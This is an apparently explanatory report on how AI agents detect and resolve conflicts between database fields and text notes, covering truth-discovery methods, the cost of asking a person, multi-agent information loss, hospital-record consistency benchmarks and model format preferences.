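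An early method of this kind, TruthFinder, jointly estimates how reliable websites are and how likely the values they publish are to be true. It calculates the probability that a value is true as the probability that at least one of the sites publishing it is right. This calculation ignores sites that publish a different value, and the probability quickly approaches 1 as more sites publish the same value, even if they copy from each other. TruthFinder applies a fixed discount to limit this effect.

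Copying is a serious problem on the web. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. Three of those researchers addressed copying directly. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), use an example with five sources that list where five database researchers work:

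| | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| Source 2 | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| Source 3 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 4 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 5 | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

Source 1 is right about all five researchers. Sources 4 and 5 copied from Source 3, with some changes, so the three of them outvote Source 1 and a majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. TruthFinder accepts everything in Source 3.

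The method of Dong and colleagues begins by giving every source the same accuracy, 0.8 in this example, and then repeats four steps.

1. For each pair of sources, it estimates the probability that one copied from the other. Shared errors are the main evidence, because a fact has one true value and usually many possible false ones.
2. It reduces the votes of probable copiers.
3. It calculates the probability of each value from the remaining votes, giving more weight to accurate sources.
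4. It sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values that source provides.

In the first step, shared false values are much stronger evidence of copying than shared true ones. The paper's settings for a later experiment assume that sources are wrong 20% of the time, that each fact has 100 possible false values, and that a copier copies 80% of its values. With these settings, each true value that two sources share multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false value multiplies them by about 400, and each difference divides them by 5. Similarly, two students with the same correct answers may both have studied, but several identical wrong answers suggest that one copied from the other.

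In the second step, a probable copier still counts as a partial vote, because some of its values may be independent. Suppose three sources agree, there is a 40% chance that one source in any pair copies from the other, and copiers copy 80% of their values. The first source counts as one vote, the second as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the third as 0.68² = 0.46. Together they count as 2.14 votes instead of three.

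In the third step, the method multiplies a value's score by *nA*/(1 − *A*) for each source that lists it, where *A* is the source's accuracy and *n* is the number of possible false values. It then divides by the total score for all possible values to get a probability. With 100 possible false values, a source that is right 80% of the time contributes a factor of 400, and one that is right half the time contributes a factor of 100.

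After the first round, the method still rated Source 3 above Source 1, at 0.53 to 0.52. By the fourth round, it had identified the correct employer for all five researchers. It stopped after 11 rounds with estimated accuracies of 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, close to the true values of 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

The researchers also tested it on real data, using 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookstores. The task was to find each book's authors, and the researchers checked the results for 100 books against their covers.

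| Method | Share of books with correct authors |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Estimating accuracy only | 79% |
| Detecting copying only | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with similar values supporting each other | 89% |

TruthFinder also reached 83%, but without its allowance for similar values it did no better than a majority vote. That version estimated the bookstores' average accuracy at 0.91, but a check against the book covers gave 0.54. Popular sources were not especially reliable either, as a vote among only the ten stores that others seemed to copy most was right for 58% of the books. In simulations with many copiers, methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a simple vote, because the copies made a bad source look accurate.

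### Why two sources are too few

This method doesn't settle a conflict between one field and one note. If both sources start with the same accuracy, their values get the same score in the third step, the fourth step gives both sources the same new accuracy, and the next round repeats the tie. Adding more customers with one field and one note each doesn't help, because agreements raise both sources' accuracy equally and disagreements lower it equally. The simpler version of the method, which ignores accuracy, breaks ties at random.

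Giving the field a higher initial accuracy estimate breaks the tie, but the field's value then prevails in every disagreement only because someone assumed the field was more accurate.

Detecting copying is also harder with just two sources, because no third source helps show which of their shared values are false. Frequent agreement could mean that both are accurate or that one copied the other. A shared error is weaker evidence of copying in a status field, which has few possible values, because two employees can easily make the same mistake about a status, while two bookstores are unlikely to invent the same wrong author. If only two wrong statuses are possible instead of 100 wrong values, a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 8 instead of 400.

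Account statuses also differ from book authors in how often they change. Dong and colleagues deal with facts that rarely change and look at all the sources at one moment, so their method would treat a billing field that was right until 5 March as a source with an error.

The company therefore needs evidence from outside the two records, such as a third source with a separate origin or a sample of customers whose status it has checked. With a few hundred checked cases, it can measure the rates for Bayes' rule directly and has little need for truth discovery.

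Some newer software treats a document's style as a sign of reliability. *DataRecycle* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects figures from web pages into a table and stores the sentence behind each one. It gives each page a trust score based on its citations, its density of names and numbers, and how neutral its tone is. The paper states that this score is not a calibrated probability that a claim is correct. A support note about a customer's phone call would probably score badly on citations because it has no reason to include any, but their absence has no bearing on whether the customer called.

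DataRecycle also adds up the scores of pages that agree. In the paper's example, three pages with scores of 80% give one figure for a country's solar capacity, and a page with a score of 20% gives another. The first figure gets 92% of the total weight. If the three pages had all reworded the same press release, they should count as one source, and the figure should get 80%. DataRecycle removes duplicate paragraphs, but that would not catch reworded copies. When the underlying sources really contradict each other, it keeps all the figures and leaves the choice to the user.

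### When asking is worth the cost

Leaving the choice to a person also has a cost. The agent can send the invoice, hold it, or have someone phone the customer first. In the invented figures used earlier, billing a customer who has left costs 40 and delaying a valid invoice costs 5. Suppose a phone call costs 2 in staff time and always shows whether the customer has left.

If *q* is the probability that the customer has cancelled, sending has an expected cost of 40*q* and holding has an expected cost of 5(1 − *q*). Calling costs 2 whatever the answer. It is the cheapest option when both of the others cost more than 2, which happens when *q* is between 0.05 and 0.6. The results for the three probabilities in the earlier calculations are:

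| Probability of cancellation | Send | Hold | Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 19.6 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 6%, after a refresh | 2.4 | 4.7 | 2 |
| 98%, from counting a copy twice | 39.3 | 0.1 | 2 |

The call is worthwhile at 49%, and still barely worthwhile at 6%, because billing someone who has left is so expensive. The third row shows why the copying error is so damaging. An agent that wrongly believes the probability is 98% will hold the invoice without calling anyone, and so miss the chance to discover its mistake.

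More generally, let *a* be the cost of billing someone who has left, *b* the cost of delaying a valid invoice, and *k* the cost of asking. Asking has the lowest expected cost when *q* lies between *k*/*a* and 1 − *k*/*b*. If *k* is more than *ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is about 4.4 here, asking is never worthwhile. The answer is most valuable when sending and holding have equal expected costs, which happens here at an 11% probability of cancellation. Chow published a rule of the same form in 1970 for systems that can decline to answer at a fixed cost, and Pham Van and Tran apply it to language models.

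For all 3,681 customers with an active field and a cancellation note, sending every invoice would cost 72,000, holding every invoice 9,405, and calling every customer 7,362. Calling would cost about a tenth as much as sending, but only about a fifth less than holding. A small company that couldn't make so many calls would lose little by holding the invoices.

These results depend on rates that the company may know only roughly. If 2% of active customers have mistaken cancellation notes instead of 1%, the probability of cancellation falls from 49% to 32%, and calling is still the cheapest option. If the rate is 0.5%, the probability rises to 66%, and holding becomes slightly cheaper, at 1.7. The company can tolerate this much error because choosing wrongly between calling and holding costs little in either case.

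If only half of customers answer the phone, the company pays for an average of two calls per useful answer, so each one effectively costs 4. Calling is then worthwhile only when *q* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and at 49% the agent should hold the invoice.

The customer's answer is better evidence than a phone log or the word of the employee who wrote the note, since it doesn't depend on the field or the note. The employee can say whether the note is on the right account, but if they misunderstood the caller, they will probably repeat the misunderstanding. A phone log can confirm that the customer called on 5 March, but not what the customer wanted.

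Suppose the agent is instead deciding whether to close the account, which is harder to undo. Closing the account of someone who is still a customer costs 200, and leaving it open costs 40 if the customer has gone. If a call costs 2 and always gets an answer, calling is now the cheapest option for any probability of cancellation between 5% and 99%. Even an agent that had counted the copied note twice would call before closing the account.

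Each call also gives the company a checked case, which it can use to improve its estimates of the rates. But these cases are not a random sample, because the agent calls only when it is uncertain. To find out whether the agent is right when it is confident, the company would also have to call some customers whose invoices the agent would otherwise have sent or held without asking.

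## Noticing that two sources disagree

An agent can weigh a field against a note, or have someone phone the customer, only if it knows the two disagree. To find out, it has to fetch both records into a single model's context, match the names, line up the dates, turn loosely worded text into something it can check against a field, and compare the results. If any of these steps fails, the agent sends the invoice without mentioning a conflict, so the failures all look the same from outside.

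An agent can miss many conflicts even when each step is fairly reliable. If each of the six steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the agent would notice only 53% of conflicts.

### Fetching both records

Many company systems choose a source before they look anything up. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) describes agents with a routing layer that classifies each question as one for documents, the database, or both. Its example of a question for both is what service a company has promised on a customer's current order, since the terms may be in a document and the order's status in a database. "Is this account active?" looks like a question for the database alone, and if the router classifies it that way, the agent never sees the cancellation note.

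*Executable Schema Contracts* (2026) describes one such routing order. Its agent defaults to a structured lookup for typed fields with a fixed set of values, which would include an account status, and uses text search for unstructured evidence. A filter then checks whether the retrieved evidence supports the proposed answer. If the agent had fetched only the status field, "active" would pass this check because the field supports it.

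Searching every kind of record at once doesn't guarantee that both values turn up. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MMEnterprise-Bench*, simulated 7,140 records from 30 workplace projects, including chat messages, emails, meeting notes and slides. When a simulated employee corrected a figure, the old figure stayed in the earlier records. The researchers asked ten models 1,613 questions about these records. For each question, a search program fetched the 10 or 50 records that seemed most relevant, and the model answered from those.

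In 212 of the questions, different sources gave conflicting versions of the same information. All the models did much worse on these than on questions that only required them to extract a stated fact:

| Model | Extraction, 10 records | Extraction, 50 records | Conflicting sources, 10 records | Conflicting sources, 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.5% | 77.6% | 36.3% | 55.2% |
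| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.9% | 78.0% | 28.8% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.1% | 73.9% | 22.6% | 35.8% |
| Kimi-VL-16B | 56.3% | 57.5% | 11.8% | 15.6% |

Missing records explain part of the gap. Across the benchmark, the search found 41.3% of the necessary records when it fetched 10 and 57.0% when it fetched 50. Missing records affect noticing a conflict more than looking up a simple fact, because a model needs both records to notice that they disagree. If a search has a 57% chance of finding each record, and the chances are independent, it finds both only 32% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since two records about the same thing tend to share words that a search can match.

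Fetching more records helps only a model that can use them effectively. When the search fetched 100 records instead of 50, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall accuracy rose from 68.0% to 75.9%, while that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B fell from 25.0% to 22.2%. Even the best model could confuse several versions of the same information. In one project, a revised memo corrected the number of interviews from 43 to 34 and added a new row containing the number 23, while a page in the team's shared workspace still had 32. When asked for the number in the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34 instead of 23. In another project, a model gave the current deadline when asked for the previous one, although the records contained both.

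These scores combine noticing a conflict with choosing the right value. Some of the questions also reveal that something has changed, which nobody tells the agent with the invoice. One, for example, asks which deadline applies "after the correction".

An agent that runs its own searches can search again, but it may stop once it has an answer. *MExAS* (2026), a test of exhaustive searching, points out that finding a correct answer doesn't show that a search is complete. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, often missed items they should have found. Anthropic's Claude Code could be much less efficient than a simple program that checked everything. For a single customer, checking everything is usually practical, because it means reading one row of a table and perhaps a dozen notes.

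### Getting both values to the same model

On larger jobs, a lead agent often divides the work among several workers, each with its own context, and combines their reports. If one worker reads the billing database and another reads the support notes, the system has fetched both values, but no single model has had both in its context.

*Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often conflicts disappear in this way. The researchers used 11 tasks from a legal benchmark in which agents review a company's documents and write a report on anything worrying. They planted 73 conflicts by changing a number in some documents but not others, so that a company might have two different revenues for the same year. The agents received their usual instructions, which did not mention the conflicts. A conflict counted as detected only if the final report flagged the discrepancy,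 said that someone needed to resolve it, and described the numbers accurately.

Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) did every task twice under each of three arrangements, with similar budgets. This gave them 438 chances to detect a conflict under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Agents read both values | Lead agent had both values | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
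| One agent does everything | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Lead may delegate | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Lead must delegate | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

Under compulsory delegation, each worker read an assigned share of the documents, and the lead could not open any of them. The team found more of the evidence this way but detected fewer of the conflicts. The workers read both values in 301 cases but passed both on in only 106 (35.2%).

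A worker has little reason to include a plausible revenue figure in its summary if it can't see that another worker has read a different one. Likewise, the worker assigned to the support notes might report "no open complaints" and leave out a cancellation that appeared to need no further action. Reports omitted at least one of the two conflicting values in 73.2% of cases when different workers had read them, and in 50.5% when a single worker had read both.

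The final report also failed to flag 49 of the 107 conflicts for which the lead had received both values. In 72 of the 107, one worker had supplied both values, and the report flagged 52 of these conflicts. In the other 35, the values came from separate workers, and the report flagged only six. Presumably a worker that sees both values can point out the contradiction itself, so the lead only has to repeat it.

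How the lead agent divides the documents therefore seems to matter more than whether it delegates. When one worker had read both values, the system flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same conflicts. When the values had gone to different workers, the system flagged 10.0% and the single agent 18.9%. A company might do better to give each worker all the records for some of its customers than to give each worker one database. This evidence is indirect, because the agents' own reading determined which group a case fell into. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the test with identical evidence and varying only which agent receives it.

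All three models had their highest detection rate when delegation was optional, but no single cause clearly explains this. Claude Haiku 5.5 used workers in every run. Its agents read both values in 56.2% of cases, compared with 21.2% when it worked alone, and detection rose from 15.8% to 30.1%. The two GPT models used workers in fewer than half of their runs, and each model's workers reported both values in one case out of 146. The lead agents did almost all of the useful reading, so workers' reports can't account for much of GPT-5.6 Luna's rise in detection from 15.8% to 23.3%. With 11 tasks and two runs per model, some of that rise may be due to chance.

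A single agent also did poorly. It had both values in its context in half of all cases, but flagged the conflict in only about a third of those. Some agents may have noticed a discrepancy but not reported it, and the study does not distinguish this from failing to notice. Either way, giving one model both the field and the note is far from enough to ensure that the user learns of a conflict.

Agents have trouble pooling evidence even when they don't have to search for it. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave each agent in a group some shared facts and one private clue. Psychologists call this setting a hidden profile. No agent can work out the right decision alone, but the group can if its members share what they know. According to the summary in *Consilience* (2026), which covers 65 tasks and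 15 models, groups often chose wrongly despite having enough information between them, and larger models were not reliably better. Human groups have the same weakness. A meta-analysis that *Consilience* cites found that people spend much more of a discussion on facts they all know than on facts only one of them knows.

Information can also be lost when work passes through several agents in succession. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested such chains and traced most of the loss to agents summarising earlier summaries. The loss disappeared when each agent summarised the original record instead. This change would not have preserved most of the conflicts that Zhang and colleagues planted, because their workers were already summarising original documents.

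### Matching names

A model with both records must first check that they describe the same thing. An account number is usually enough to match customer records, and *Beyond Document Retrieval* recommends converting every name in a question to a standard identifier before querying a database. Hospital records are harder to match because a doctor may write "Tylenol" or "white count" where the tables have "acetaminophen" and "white blood cells".

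Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *EHRCon*, asked trained annotators to compare 105 hospital notes with a database by hand. The records came from MIMIC-III, which covers about 40,000 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The researchers matched terms in the notes to database entries by using a list of medical abbreviations, having GPT-4 convert brand names to generic ones, and searching the tables for similar spellings. The annotators checked 4,101 items, each a number or an event such as the start of a drug, and found 1,168 (28.5%) inconsistent with the tables. They did not mark either source as correct, because both can contain errors.

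A mistake in matching can create a conflict that doesn't exist. Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026), in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, compared Wikipedia's tables and text with Wikidata, a database that stores facts as a graph of people, places and things joined by relations such as "director". They started with 2,870 questions that had known answers in Wikipedia. A language model translated each question into a Wikidata query, and their program, Kontrast, compared the two answers. With the largest model they tried, Qwen3-235B, the comparable answers divided as follows:

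| Result | Share | Wikipedia answer | Wikidata answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 38.6% | George II | George II of Great Britain |
| Wikidata has more detail | 11.3% | A film's year of release | Release dates in several countries |
| Wikipedia has more detail | 9.4% | Seven actors in a film | One of the seven |
| Different times | 2.0% | Finale of a series' second season | Finale of its third season |
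| Different answer | 38.7% | Dakar is 22 m above sea level | Dakar is 10 m above sea level |

Not all of the 61.4% of answers that failed to match fully are contradictions between Wikipedia and Wikidata. As described earlier, differences in detail and time only look like contradictions, and even the two elevations for Dakar may come from different places in the city. The largest category also includes queries that fetched the wrong fact. For a question about who ran fastest in the first semi-final of the men's 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics, the table's answer was Justin Gatlin, but the query returned Usain Bolt because Wikidata had no way to distinguish the first semi-final from the second.

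The share of mismatches also depended on the translator. For the same sources, it was 68.4% with a small model, Qwen3-4B, and 61.4% with Qwen3-235B. The two models produced answers to somewhat different sets of questions, but weaker translation probably explains much of the gap. One annotator checked 80 of Kontrast's labels and agreed with all of them. The annotator judged only whether each label correctly described the two answers, so "different answer" would count as correct even if the query was about the wrong thing.

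A billing agent could wrongly report a contradiction if it confused two status columns in the database, one for the customer's login and one for the subscription. An "active" login doesn't contradict a note that the customer cancelled. A person who sees the context can often spot this kind of error, so the system in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), which compares text with text, shows users the surrounding context along with each possible contradiction.

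### Lining up times

The note and the field must also refer to the same time, and notes are often vague about when something happened. The EHRCon annotators followed three rules:

- If a note gave an exact date or time, the table had to match it exactly.
- If a note used a phrase such as "around the time of admission", they accepted entries from a day before to a day after.
- If a note gave no time, they searched the whole hospital stay for a discharge summary, and a day either side of the note's date for a doctor's or nurse's note.

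Even with these rules, 56% of the discrepancies involved time. In 58% of those, the note and the table were an hour apart, so one-hour differences make up about a third of all the discrepancies in the dataset. Kwon and colleagues suspect that software caused at least some of them, since it is hard to see why so many people would make the same one-hour mistake. They also warn that processing MIMIC-III to protect patients' privacy may have introduced inconsistencies that aren't in the hospital's own records.

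A program that reports every one-hour difference between a database field and a note would give its users too many trivial alerts, but if it ignored all such differences, it could miss a drug that a nurse actually gave an hour late. The right tolerance depends on the fact being checked. For a subscription that ends at midnight, an hour can determine whether the customer owes another month.

### Turning an interpretation into a measurement

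Often the database contains only the measurements behind a judgment in the note. For example, no field in the hospital tables directly confirms the phrase "anaemia on admission". To check it, someone has to know that anaemia means low haemoglobin, find the blood tests from around the day of admission, and see whether the results were low enough to count as anaemia.

The EHRCon dataset left out most statements of this kind. Three of its creators and ten new colleagues added them in EHR-ReasonCon, a larger dataset of 8,042 items built from the same 105 notes. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset. Eight annotators looked up thresholds in medical references and consulted doctors on difficult cases. Some statements required a series of measurements. To confirm that a patient had no fever from day 3 to day 5 but developed one on day 6, an annotator had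 to check the temperatures for all four days. Other statements stood for several facts at once, such as "Chem-7", a panel of seven blood tests.

The rules also let annotators use common sense, such as treating a note about a patient's hand as consistent with a table entry for a finger. This avoids many false alarms, but it could also hide a mistake about where an injury was. Two trained annotators worked on each note with the same instructions, and they initially gave the same label to 88.8% of the items that both had identified. They then settled their differences, and a reviewer checked every note.

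Support notes need similar translation, and so do code comments when a program checks whether they are out of date. The note "Customer is moving to a competitor in April" contains neither "cancelled" nor "active", so an agent has to infer that the account should still be active in March but probably not in May.

### Contradictions and missing records

The annotators labelled 2,195 of the 8,042 items (27.3%) inconsistent. In 51.3% of these cases, the table contained a value that conflicted with the note, and in the other 48.7% it contained nothing to support the note's statement. Outright contradictions therefore made up about 14% of all items.

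| Type of note | Items | Inconsistent | Share of inconsistent items with no supporting record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 3,497 | 1,456 (41.6%) | 50.1% |
| Doctor's note | 2,841 | 453 (15.9%) | 41.2% |
| Nurse's note | 1,704 | 286 (16.8%) | 57.5% |

Discharge summaries had by far the highest rate of mismatches. Doctors and nurses write their daily notes as events happen, but a discharge summary is written at the end and covers the entire stay, so dates are easier to confuse. More than half of the mismatched details in discharge summaries were times. In nurses' notes, just over half were values, such as vital signs or fluid intake.

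A missing record is evidence against a note only if the table is supposed to be complete. A hospital expects staff to record every dose of a drug, but it may not require them to record how well a patient slept. An agent that treats a missing entry for either as a conflict will raise many alerts about facts the database was never meant to hold.

### Automating the comparison

Programs that carry out the whole process have mostly failed before the final comparison. EHRCon reports that GPT-3.5, given the note and a description of the tables and asked to check one against the other, correctly classified only 10.1% of the items that annotators had labelled. CheckEHR, the paper's own program, divides the work into eight stages and correctly classified 61.1% with the same model.

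The researchers then replaced some of CheckEHR's stages with correct answers, using a quarter of the test data. Supplying the items to check raised the score to 76.1%. Adding the right tables and the type of time expression raised it to 82.5%, and adding the note's statements in the form of table entries raised it to 92.8%. GPT-3.5, already an old model in 2024, could compare two values well enough once someone had matched them up.

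The 2026 paper introduced a newer program, EHR-Inspector, which follows the annotators' method more closely:

1. It divides a note into sections by topic. It also finds key dates, such as the day of an operation, so that it can convert "postoperative day 3" into a calendar date.
2. It looks in each section for anything that matches an entry in the patient's own tables. It then searches a wider catalogue of more than 14,000 possible entries, to catch statements that the patient's tables ought to support but don't.
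3. It discards past history and future plans, because the tables cover only the current stay.
4. It checks the remaining items using search tools. These can find entries with similar names or meanings, list an entry's usual values, and retrieve measurements from a given period. The program keeps recent results so that it doesn't have to repeat a search.
5. It labels each item consistent or inconsistent.

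The researchers measured recall, the share of the annotators' items that the program found and labelled correctly, and precision, the share of the program's items that it labelled correctly. The table gives recall first.

| Model | Discharge summaries | Doctors' notes | Nurses' notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.4% / 71.7% | 79.6% / 71.8% | 72.5% / 71.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 56.2% / 65.3% | 55.3% / 65.2% | 60.4% / 62.9% |
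| MedGemma 27B | 48.7% / 45.0% | 28.6% / 33.4% | 50.3% / 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 30.0% / 59.1% | 27.5% / 55.0% | 28.4% / 61.4% |

For these figures, another language model marked the answers and accepted any that were medically reasonable, even if they differed from the annotators'. Under stricter marking, Gemini's results for discharge summaries fell to 69.3% and 62.8%. All four models date from 2025. MedGemma's medical training did not make up for weaker reasoning about the tables.

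The figures are also a weaker measure of conflict detection than they seem, because they count items correctly labeled consistent as well as those correctly labeled inconsistent. The annotators found about 73% of the items consistent, so a program that identified every item and called all of them consistent would score about 73% on both measures, or 84% on doctors' notes, without detecting a single conflict. EHR-Inspector doesn't work like that, but a hospital can't tell from its scores what share of conflicts it would catch.

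The researchers also removed parts of the program to see which ones mattered, using Gemini and a separate set of 22 notes. The full program had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 74.8. The score fell to 69.8 without the division into sections and to 71.3 without the tools that retrieve measurements by date. It fell to 70.0 without the step that discards history and plans, because the program then checked many statements that the tables would never contain.

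Removing the tools that match names, however, raised the score slightly, to 76.0. Kwon and colleagues suggest that people need such tools to narrow down a large table, but a model can read much more at once, so it doesn't need them and may stop too early when it has them. This is plausible, but the gain is small, and the full program's average recall on discharge summaries varied between 72.5% and 75.2% across three runs.

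The human annotators kept using the same few sequences of tools, while EHR-Inspector tried many different combinations. Even so, the most common error for all four models was reaching a conclusion before gathering enough evidence. GPT-OSS made relatively few mistakes about time, but mainly because it often stopped before reaching the stage where they could occur.

Another error was to find an entry under one name and then search for it under another. A model might find "Heart Rate" in the table, then search for "HR" and get no results. The empty result is easy to mistake for a missing record, and so for an inconsistency.

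Gemini could describe the layout of the MIMIC database without looking anything up, so part of its success may come from having learned about MIMIC in training. When the researchers renamed the tables and columns, the F1 score fell from 74.4 to 69.7. A company's billing database is likely to be just as unfamiliar to a model, and its column names may be much less helpful than "Heart Rate".

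## Whether models favour text or tables

An agent that notices a contradiction may still choose between the field and the note for a poor reason, such as their format. A model has a *format preference* if it is more likely to accept a claim in one format than in another. An agent that prefers sentences to table rows would tend to follow the support note, even at a company where the status field is nearly always right.

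In *Format as a Prior*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in GPT-4o-mini and nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, GLM-4 and Mistral families. They took 4,000 claims from ConflictBank, a public collection of contradictory statements on encyclopaedic subjects. Each claim has a supporting passage and three counterclaims with their own passages, making 12,000 contradictory pairs. In one example, a politician called Marie-France de Rose is a member of the European Parliament according to one passage and a provincial deputy in Barcelona according to another.

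GPT-4o-mini rewrote the passages so that the two sides of each pair had different formats:

- plain text, which needed no rewriting;
- a table with labelled columns;
- an infobox, which is a list of labels and values like the summary box beside a Wikipedia article;
- a knowledge graph, written as a list of triples such as (Marie-France de Rose, elected_in, 2019).

To make the models rely on the passages rather than memory, the researchers asked each model every question 16 times without evidence and kept only the questions for which it never produced the factual claim. They also shuffled the order of the two passages, because models can favour whichever comes first or last.

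### Two measures of bias

Each answer could support the first source, the second, or both. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers, and its labels matched a human's in 599 of 600 checked cases. The researchers then calculated two measures:

dual coverage rate = both / (first only + second only + both)

format preference ratio = first only / (first only + second only)

For example, when Qwen3-8B read a table and a text that contradicted each other, it gave only the table's claim 475 times, only the text's claim 1,197 times, and both claims 189 times. It gave both claims in 10.2% of cases (its dual coverage rate). When it gave only one claim, it gave the table's 28.4% of the time (its format preference ratio for the table), where 50% would mean no preference.

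Averaging the counts for the ten models gives these results:

| Formats in conflict | Preferred format, among one-sided answers | Answers that gave both claims |
|---|---|---|
| Text and table | Text, 73% | 13% |
| Text and infobox | Text, 71% | 8% |
| Text and knowledge graph | Knowledge graph, 51% | 11% |
| Knowledge graph and table | Knowledge graph, 72% | 12% |
| Knowledge graph and infobox | Knowledge graph, 75% | 10% |
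| Infobox and table | Infobox, 54% | 24% |
| Text and text | | 30% |

Models clearly favoured text and knowledge graphs over tables and infoboxes, with little difference between the first two. A preference of this size could cause many errors. If the field is right in 90% of conflicts, and an agent follows the note 73% of the time whichever record is right, the agent will choose correctly in only about 32% of conflicts (0.9 × 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.73).

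The average dual coverage rate for mixed formats ranged from 3% for GLM-4 to 24% for the larger Gemma model. With two plain texts, the same models had the lowest and highest rates, at 11% and 44%. Using one format therefore helped models give both claims, but even the best model usually gave only one.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the mixture of formats. But infoboxes and tables are also different formats, and the models gave both claims almost twice as often with that pair as with text and a table. Infoboxes and tables are both short summaries, so a large gap in detail between the sources may matter as much as a difference in format.

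### Detail or format

Converting a passage to a table can remove much of its detail. One passage about de Rose is a scene of more than 300 words, including a conversation with an intern and a message about a city project. The table made from it has one row, listing a name, position, location and responsibility. Another passage cites the European Parliament's website and quotes two politicians, but the triples made from it leave out the website and the quotations. A reader could reasonably find the longer version more convincing. The researchers' manual check found the key facts intact in 592 of 600 conversions, but it did not require conversions to keep the supporting detail.

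In a further test, the researchers varied the number of facts in the table while leaving the text unchanged. GPT-4o-mini favoured the table over the text in 24% of one-sided answers when the table had four facts, 31% when it had eight, and 39% when it had twelve. The model also preferred longer tables to shorter ones, choosing a twelve-fact table over a four-fact table in 68% of one-sided answers.

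In the second test, the text and the structured version contained the same facts. Text still won, but the order of the other formats changed:

| Format | Share against text, original conversion | Share against text, same facts |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 27% | 40% |
| Knowledge graph | 51% | 34% |
| Infobox | 29% | 23.5% |

Much of the apparent preference for knowledge graphs over tables therefore probably came from their content. The preference for text over tables shrank but remained, and it varied by model. Mistral followed the table in 34% of one-sided answers, while the larger Gemma model was almost neutral, at 48%.

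A test of damaged structure provides weaker evidence than the paper suggests for its conclusion that models consistently favour intact structure. The researchers randomly replaced brackets, colons and separators with blanks or other characters, giving each mark a 45% or 90% chance of replacement. When models compared an intact version with a heavily damaged one in the same format, they chose the intact infobox 56% of the time, the intact table 53%, and the intact knowledge graph only 48%. When the alternative was plain text, they chose an intact table 40% of the time and a heavily damaged one 36%. A knowledge-graph triple is still easy to read without its brackets, so perhaps the models had little reason to distrust it.

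### Attention to each source

Liu and colleagues also measured how much *attention* three of the smaller models gave to each source. Attention is how a language model weights the different parts of its input as it produces each word. They then compared the difference in attention between the two sources with the dual coverage rate.

Models gave both claims less often when the gap was larger. The correlations were −0.31 for Llama, −0.37 for Mistral and −0.54 for Qwen, but each is based on only six points, one for each pair of formats, so even the strongest could easily be due to chance. Attention was also a poor guide to which claim a model would choose. In about 82% of the one-sided cases, the models favoured the source that had received *less* attention.

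An experiment that changed the attention directly is better evidence. If the text received 0.3 of the attention and the table 0.1, the researchers scaled both to the average, 0.2, by multiplying the weights within the text by two-thirds and doubling those within the table. They repeated this for every word the model generated. The dual coverage rate, averaged over the six pairs of formats, rose in all three models:

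| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5% | 13.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.4% | 36.2% |

Balancing the attention hardly changed the models' format preferences. Qwen3-8B, for instance, chose the table over the text 30% of the time before the balancing and 27% afterwards. The models became somewhat more likely to mention both claims, but they still weren't neutral when they picked one.

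The gains are also modest compared with the effect of other details in the set-up. The main experiment used a compressed version of the same Llama model, which gave both claims in 14% of its answers. The version used here gave both in 29% before any intervention. That difference, whatever its cause, was about twice as large as the effect of balancing the attention.

The prompt's instruction to answer "concisely" also discourages the models from describing a disagreement. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested a similar restriction, an instruction to answer with only a person's full name. Without it, the models reported more contradictions but still missed a large majority. The wording therefore probably doesn't fully explain the low dual coverage rates.

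### Newer models

All ten models in the main study are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of stronger models in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, though they used knowledge-graph triples instead of tables. They gave 12 models a text and a set of triples, made one of the two sources support a wrong answer, and warned the models that the evidence might conflict. The figures below are for 802 simple questions that either source could answer alone.

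| Model | Correct, no conflict | Correct, triples wrong | Correct, text wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3% | 32.1% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4% | 30.3% | 53.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 79.3% | 33.2% | 40.2% |
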